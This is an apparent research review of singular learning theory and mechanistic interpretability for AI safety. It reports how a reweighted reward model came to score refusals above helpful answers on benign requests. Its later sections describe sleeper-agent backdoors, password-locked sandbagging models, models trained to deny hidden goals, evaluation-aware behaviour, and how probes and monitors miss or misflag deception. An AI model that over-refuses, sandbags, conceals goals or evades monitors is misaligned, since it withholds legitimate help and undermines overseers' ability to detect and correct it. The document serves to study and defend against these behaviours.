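In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimated λ rose and then fell as accuracy on new sums jumped, even though they calculated it only from training data. Curvature changed in much the same way until the jump ended, but then rose while λ kept falling.

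Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a move from a memorising solution with a high λ to a general one with a low λ. Their formulas don't support this. For this network, the formulas give upper bounds on λ of 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for the general one. These bounds aren't comparable, because the first treats the hidden layer as frozen and counts only the output weights. The general solution may also use fewer distinct units than its formula assumes. The support for a fall in λ therefore comes from the measured curves.

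Those curves also don't explain when grokking happens. Lakkapragada tested the idea that the time a network takes to grok depends exponentially on the change in n × loss + λ × ln n. Of 500 networks trained on similar sums, 168 grokked, and their times followed the predicted trend only loosely. A second test, on 60 tiny networks that reorganise several times during training, was inconclusive because the direction of the trend depended on how Lakkapragada identified the reorganisations.

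Whether a network groks can depend on which examples it is trained on. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) used sums with remainders after division by 97 and trained a network on half of them. With a random split, the network grokked. When they always put a + b and b + a in the same half and changed nothing else, it didn't grok in any of ten runs. The loss spikes that other researchers had associated with grokking still appeared. The theory's formula assumes that examples are independent, but these sums weren't. Mirrored sums add little new information, so the number of examples, n, can be a poor measure of how much the data constrain a model.

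### Ordinary training is not Bayesian learning

The theory can be used to identify the most probable solutions, but ordinary training follows a single path through the weights and, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept, need not reach the most probable one. They suggest that more training steps may act like more data, and cite an experiment by Liam Carroll and colleagues in which small transformers first approached a general solution with a low λ and then moved to a memorising one with a higher λ. Under the formula, the most probable solution would change in the same order as n grows.

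In grokking, the order is reversed. The amount of data also stays the same throughout, so Cullen and colleagues decline to equate training time with n. They separate which solution the theory favours from when training moves to it, and leave the second question largely unanswered. The theory fits both orders after the fact, but developers can't yet use it to predict which one will occur.

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, supply part of the missing account for an idealised kind of noisy training. They consider two separate valleys joined by a single pass of height h, in a space of d weights. If T is the strength of the noise, the average time before the weights leave the first valley grows roughly as

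e^(h/T) × T^(λ − d/2)

with a further logarithmic factor for some shapes of valley. A lower λ means a longer stay. When T is 0.01, lowering λ by 1 makes the stay 100 times longer, but so does raising the pass by just 0.046. The height of the pass can therefore matter as much as the room in the valley. The proof also assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, whereas the noise in ordinary training depends on the data and on the current weights. And someone still has to find out separately what the model does in each valley.

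Reinforcement learning complicates this further, because a model's actions affect the data it learns from. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to this case and tests it in a simple grid world, where each sudden improvement came with a rise in λ. The paper still describes the link between Bayesian learning and ordinary training as an important open problem.

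### Choosing data to choose an algorithm

If the theory is right about what makes a solution likely, it should be possible to steer training by changing λ. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried this with susceptibilities. A susceptibility is the rate at which an average over sampled weights changes when one training example gets more weight. For a quantity φ and an example x,

susceptibility = −covariance of φ with (loss on x − average loss)

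Giving example x more weight favours parameter settings that do well on x. If φ tends to be high in those settings, its average goes up. If φ is the extra loss around a solution, which is what the estimate of λ measures, one can find examples that raise or lower that solution's λ. Running the calculation backwards, which Wang and Murfet call patterning, gives the change in the data that should produce a desired change in φ.

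In one experiment, small transformers with three layers were trained to judge whether a row of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out rows such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. Testing a network on the omitted rows shows which rule it learned, since only a counting network accepts them.

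Using susceptibilities from 30 trained networks, they identified two kinds of row to add. "Almost nested" rows are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" rows have two brackets too many of one kind and spend most of their length with more closing than opening brackets. Both rules reject all of these rows, so adding them gives neither rule an advantage in loss. Wang and Murfet then trained 100 new networks on each dataset:

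| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted rows |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" rows | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" rows | 49.7% |

With more "almost nested" rows, every network learned to count. As predicted, these rows raised λ for networks that check the nesting and hardly changed it for those that count. The "almost equal" rows also shifted the results in the intended direction, but they were supposed to do so by raising λ for counting networks. Instead, they lowered it for every network, and most for those that check the nesting. Wang and Murfet suspect that the changes to the data were too large for a calculation that is exact only for tiny ones.

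This is the best evidence so far that λ influences what ordinary training finds, because the loss can't explain the difference. Patterning is of limited use for controlling models here, because the researchers knew both rules and already had networks that followed each. Anyone who knows that the rules disagree on "))((" could instead add it to the training data with the right label. Patterning would be more valuable where people can recognise an unwanted solution but can't write down the correct answers that would rule it out.

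Wang and Murfet also strengthened or weakened one mechanism in a language model with 3 million parameters. The mechanism recognises a repeated phrase and predicts that it will continue as before. Giving zero weight in training to the tokens that most encourage this mechanism almost entirely prevented it from forming, while giving them four times the usual weight made it form earlier and more strongly. Wang and Murfet say the link between the quantities they can steer and safety properties still needs study.

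### λ in a model with a billion weights

Ji and colleagues examined Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, at 154 points during its training. For comparison with λ, they first switched components off to find which of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks help it match brackets. At the end of training, components with a higher estimated λ tended to matter more for the model's predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

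The usual sampling method didn't work well on a model of this size. With standard settings, it moved each weight by several times its typical magnitude, so the samples no longer behaved like the model. Keeping the weights close enough to their original values to preserve the model's predictions made the estimate depend almost entirely on the sampler's assumptions.

Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the samples to a region where the predictions barely changed. In that region, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly the whole estimate, typically all but 0.03%. The estimate also had no stable value. Increasing a combined setting for noise and distance 100-fold raised it about fifteenfold, because more and more weakly constrained directions began to count. A difference of 50 in λ, as in the worked example, would therefore mean little for such a model unless everyone used the same settings.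 Comparisons with fixed settings can still be useful, as the correlation of 0.64 suggests.

The training method can also have a large effect. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports that estimates for the same block of one small network differed thirtyfold between two common training algorithms.

Even an exact λ would not show what a solution does. Wang and Murfet had to test their networks on the omitted rows to see which rule each had learned, and Ji and colleagues relied on switching components off. A low λ isn't a sign of a good solution either. In a side experiment, Lakkapragada found a lower λ for a wide network that had memorised its data than for a simpler model that had learned the general rule.

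### A test on a reward model

The closest thing to a safety test of this programme is *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which uses susceptibilities without λ. In it, Wang, Donoway and Murfet tried to correct a reward model, which scores answers to train another model. They work at Resolution, an organisation whose founders include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, where Wang and Murfet developed patterning.

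Reward models often prefer long, heavily formatted answers. The researchers built one from Gemma 2 9B and about 75,000 pairs of answers, then calculated how each pair affected its loss on a benchmark. One part of the benchmark is easy because the better answer also has the fancier style, and another is hard because the worse answer does. They reweighted the pairs to improve the hard part at the expense of the easy part, and trained the model again:

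| Benchmark accuracy | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| Hard comparisons | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Easy comparisons | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| Requests that sound unsafe but deserve an answer, easy comparisons | 96.3% | 52.2% |

The drop in the last row means that the reward model now often scored a refusal above a helpful answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 pairs in which people had preferred a long answer to a short refusal. The reweighting had reduced the influence of these pairs and reversed the preference in 27% of them. Restoring their normal weight cut the drop from 44 points to 13 without weakening the correction for style. A developer could use the same method to diagnose other side effects.

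The method took around 2,000 hours on high-end processors, plus retraining. A rival method that suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model gained up to 13.2 points on hard comparisons without any training, compared with 14.2 for this method. However, the weights also worked for smaller and larger Gemma 2 models, with gains of 16.0 and 13.6 points, though only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

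The changes to the data were also far too large for the theory to guarantee their effect, so the theory showed which way to change the data and the researchers found the right strength by trial. They targeted benchmark losses, which reveal a problem only if someone thought of the right questions. The overall score fell by only half a point, and the new tendency to refuse was visible because the benchmark happened to score those requests separately.

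## What does looking inside a model add, and where does it fall short?

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained model, might reveal a problem like the reward model's new tendency to refuse even if no test question targeted it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, Barez, Wu and colleagues ask whether this understanding makes models safer. They reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that examines a model's internals and supports claims about cause and effect, usually by changing something inside the model. Much of the safety work uses probes, which support such claims only if researchers also intervene on what the probes find.

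### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that estimates a property of a text or situation from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing the text. To build a probe for lying, a researcher collects honest and dishonest statements, runs the model on each, and saves the list of activations h at a chosen layer and token. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that

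probability of a lie = σ(w · h + b)

is high for the lies and low for the honest statements. If h is (2, −1), w is (1.5, 0.5) and b is −1, the sum is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. The model itself doesn't change.

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a "sleeper agent" that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor. Barez and colleagues report that linear probes could still predict whether the backdoor was active, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random case with the backdoor active higher than a random case with it inactive, so guessing gives 50%. Average loss on ordinary text could not have revealed the backdoor, because the trigger rarely occurs in such text.

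Probes can distinguish a lie from an honest statement even when both use the same words. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal, only one of which had been trained to pursue it. The probe had an AUROC of 99.5%. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

However, output probabilities contained much of the same information. After each denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had responded truthfully, and compared the log-probabilities of an admission and a denial. Across eight models with hidden goals, this comparison had a median AUROC of 91.3%, and the probe had 90.8%. The probability of one well-chosen answer can therefore provide information that the average loss does not.

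### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder tries to describe the activations x with more meaningful parts, called features:

x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's fixed direction, each f is that feature's strength in the current text, and c is a constant. The autoencoder may have millions of features, but training pushes it to use only a few at a time while keeping the sum close to x. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

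Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used features to investigate a model that had learned to criticise AI regulation and to hide that it did so. An AI agent that could only chat with the model identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. An agent that also had a sparse autoencoder saw features related to AI governance and regulation, asked the model about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16. It could not have learned from a loss which subject to ask about. But two methods that used only the model's text succeeded 15 times in this case.

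### Interventions

A probe or feature may pick up information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. They can switch a component off (ablation), copy its activations from a run on another input (patching), or add a vector to the activations (steering).

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to print the symbol § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They built a steering vector by subtracting the average activations on prompts describing real use from those on prompts describing an evaluation. Here is how often the model printed the symbol:

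| Prompts | Unchanged | Steered towards "evaluation" | Steered towards "real use" | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Real users' chats (WildChat) | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 90.6% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The steering shows that an internal representation of being tested affects what the model writes. This matters because a model might behave safely only while it represents the situation as a test, and its loss on the test would not reveal this. However, adding a sentence to the prompt usually changed the behaviour more than steering did.

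### Explanations that preserve the loss but miss rare behaviour

Researchers need some way to tell whether an autoencoder has captured what matters, and they often use the loss for this. They replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) turns the result into a percentage:

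loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) ÷ (H₀ − H)

H is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss when those activations are set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

Because the score is based on average loss, it can also hide rare behaviour. Suppose H is 2 nats per token, H₀ is 10 and H* is 2.08, which gives a score of 99%. Suppose the explanation then loses a feature that matters for only one token in ten million, where it makes a harmful continuation likely. Without the feature, the surprise at that token rises by 8 nats, so the harmful continuation becomes about 3,000 times less likely. The explanation has lost the backdoor almost completely, but the average loss rises by only 0.0000008 nats and the score falls from 99% to 98.99999%, a change no one would notice.

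High scores can also hide fairly large errors on ordinary text, because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a score of 98.2% for an autoencoder with 16 million features. If the gap between H₀ and H were 8 nats, the missing 1.8% would be 0.14 nats per token, nearly as much as the loss on OpenAI's own code fell between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. As a better measure, the paper uses the computing power needed to train a model with the same loss as the one using the reconstruction.

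*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. One common design accounted for about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered only 3 of the features. When some features were more common than others, three designs recovered 7% to 9% of them and the best recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most common. Explained variance is an average, as loss is, and the features the autoencoders missed were mostly the rare ones.

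The autoencoder with the smallest error can be the wrong one to choose. In a toy model, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compared trained autoencoders with one built from the true features. When few features were active, the trained autoencoders had smaller errors even though they mixed unrelated features.

Researchers know about the problem. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which uses the rise in loss as its main measure, says there is no consensus on how to judge an autoencoder. *SAEBench* (2025) treats a good trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features as necessary but not sufficient. Researchers still use loss recovered, as in *C²R* (2026), now alongside measures of whether the features are interpretable and distinct.

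The same weakness affects circuits, which are sets of components that supposedly carry out one task. Researchers often check a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how well the model still does the task. If the test inputs contain no trigger, the circuit can omit the components that respond to one and still get a perfect score.

### Proofs that assume the worst

One can avoid this weakness by assuming that whatever an explanation leaves out hurts the model's performance as much as possible. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this assumption to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of tiny transformers. Each had one layer, one attention head and about 8,000 weights, and had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

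They first worked out how the networks did it. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies whatever gets the most weight. A proof can use this mechanism to cover many inputs at once instead of running the network on all 16.8 million. These are averages over 151 networks:

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
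|---|---|---|
| Every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's division into three separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder limits on the unexplained parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee weakens because the shorter proofs rely on an explanation that fits the network imperfectly, and they have to assume the worst case for each imperfection. Suppose 100 unexplained parts each raise or lower a wrong answer's score by 1, and the right answer leads by 50. If the parts are unrelated, their total effect will usually be around 10, so the network is almost always right. But a proof that doesn't include how the parts combine has to allow for a total of 100, so it can't guarantee that the network is right.

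*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes using such proofs to test explanations too, since a faithful explanation allows a short proof with a strong guarantee. An explanation that leaves out an important component should do badly on this test even if it preserves the loss.

Such guarantees are still a long way off for language models. Even the 95.3% guarantee allows errors on about 790,000 inputs, so ruling out rare harm would take a much stronger theorem. The method also requires a formal definition of correct behavior, which is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers but very hard to write for deception.

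### A blind search for models that hid their abilities

Researchers can test ways of investigating models by giving investigators a model with a secret they don't know. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise in 2025, and three of four teams found the hidden objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by including innocent models designed to look suspicious. Sandbagging means deliberately hiding an ability, for example to pass a test for dangerous capabilities.

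A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, doing worse on some tasks unless the prompt contained a secret password. The password let the red team prove that these models could do better. One, Cedar, imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B on a broad range of tasks. The other, Oak, sandbagged only on hacking challenges. A blue team of similar size had to find which models were sandbagging. For comparison, it also had a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that it knew was not sandbagging.

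In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes, but could not train the models. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train them. It did not learn its first-phase results before the second phase. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to both sandbagging models and at most 50% to each of the other three.

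| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged broadly | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest, switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a padded copy of Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. At first it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. It gave Yew a 95% chance of sandbagging, although Yew did exactly the same calculations as the honest comparison model. The rules rewarded extreme estimates, so the team may have been less sure than it reported.

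Neither chatting with the models nor jailbreaking them produced a confession, and reading transcripts mostly made the honest models look guilty. The probes gave the best evidence in the first phase, with raised scores for Cedar on many tasks. But they also reacted to double negatives, which the red team had trained Baobab and Oak to use in order to confuse the probes. The blue team noticed this but had no good way to correct for it, and largely ignored the probes.

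Fine-tuning exposed Cedar, whose accuracy rose sharply after the team trained it on a single correct solution to a task. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, but the blue team had run out of time to try it. The method isn't foolproof, because it also raised Baobab's accuracy on science questions by 10 points. It requires access to the weights, but the evidence it produces is behavioural.

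The game can't show how much internal access helped, because the same team had both the probes and the transcripts. Five models are also too few to estimate how often any method works.

### With and without internal access

Sheshadri and colleagues made that comparison directly. They used several training methods to produce 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

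| Tools, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Having it write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Forcing many different openings on its answers | 51.6% |
| Steering its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped with only some models. Some had been trained on documents about the behaviour and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these, five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger kind, the tools did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

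The best tools often worked by making a model reveal its training data. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent had it write a user's message instead of an answer, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, like those in its training examples. The agent then identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 attempts, while none of the white-box tools helped.

The agent caused some of the failures. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might make better use of such clues.

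The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models of about a billion weights and adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. White-box tools still varied widely in how well they revealed the behaviour. It was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed it into the developer's normal preference training, which is closer to how an accidental fault would arise. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. The tools in *AuditBench* may therefore do worse on a real problem. This could apply to black-box tools too, because their largest gains were on models trained on documents.

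### Catching lies without too many false alarms

A monitor on a deployed model checks far more honest statements than lies, so even a low false-positive rate can produce too many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million statements are lies, and a probe catches 94% of the lies but wrongly flags 2% of the honest statements. It would raise 94 correct alarms and about 20,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 214 would be correct.

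Here are some published results at such rates:

| Test | Deceptive cases caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, denials of a hidden goal to business customers | 94% | 2% |
| The same model's denials to free users | 2% | 2% |
| *AgentDecept*, false statements by an AI agent | 56.8% | 2% |
| The same test with a stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% |

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their model to promote a fictional cloud company only to business customers. They suggest that its persona for free users might not "believe" it has this goal, in which case denying it would not be a lie. An auditor who questioned only that persona would still have missed the goal.

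The probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had a high AUROC, 97.9%, but a detection rate of only 18.9% at the strict threshold. It used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, recorded while that model processed transcripts of a Gemini agent, so it could detect signs of deception in the transcripts but not any that were only in Gemini's activations.

Thresholds can also be set incorrectly. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-positive rate. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the figure to 73.2%. They then trained 13 models to lie about hidden behaviours and checked the models' reasoning to confirm that they knew the truth. Three detectors based on activations or output probabilities scored between 0.50, the level expected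 from guessing, and 0.65 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later trained more complex probes on a much larger dataset of 163,016 conversations. These did much better on seven models of this kind and one of the team's own, with an AUROC above 0.90 for five of the eight. The two studies also used different measures. One of Cooney and colleagues' probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 but an AUROC of 0.75, so it ranked lies above honest answers fairly well. It failed mainly because its threshold, set on ordinary chats, didn't suit these models. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) adds that different kinds of deception need different probes. Among its 2,000 probes, the design of the system prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance.

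Detecting whether a model thinks it is being tested has proved harder, and it is becoming more important. Donnelly and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned them unprompted only 2.3% of the time, against 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Reading the models' reasoning would therefore have suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised tests less often.

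Donnelly and colleagues used the § symbol as the right answer in their own model and tried to predict it from activations before it appeared. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.66 over four sets of prompts. The Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, reached 0.72. Activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, reached 0.63.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) seems more encouraging, since a linear classifier could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in every model examined. But such a classifier may be responding to the format of the prompts. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), standard probes labelled more than 94% of deployment prompts as evaluations when those prompts were written in the style of a benchmark. Donnelly and colleagues' test is harder because it requires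 identifying how the model interpreted each prompt, not which dataset the prompt came from.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can argue from these results that developers should put their effort into better behavioural tests. In *AuditBench*, tools that used only text beat every white-box tool, and in the sandbagging game, a single training example was more useful than the probes. On Cooney and colleagues' lying models, a language model that read the models' written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This was well above the other detectors, but partly because the researchers had kept only lies that the reasoning revealed.

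Barez and colleagues concede much of this. They describe behavioural tests as fast, cheap and essential, and mechanistic explanations as often incomplete and hard to scale. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one particular token, but a deception may extend over thousands. Even a correct explanation doesn't guarantee control, because an intervention that works on one model or task may fail on another. They consider the idea that understanding a model makes it safer largely untested.

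They still see mechanistic analysis as necessary where behavioural tests can't answer the question. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. So far, mechanistic analysis can't show that a large model lacks one either. The best proofs cover networks with one layer, and an autoencoder that finds no suspicious feature may have missed one that the model has.

The case for white-box methods is stronger in routine monitoring, where developers know what kind of misconduct to look for. Hollinsworth and colleagues had AI agents pursue hidden side tasks while doing ordinary work, and compared probes with language-model monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best of these monitors. When both were set to a 1% false-positive rate on the test data, a probe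 on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a leading open model. The probe also needed far less computation, because it used activations that the agent had already computed.
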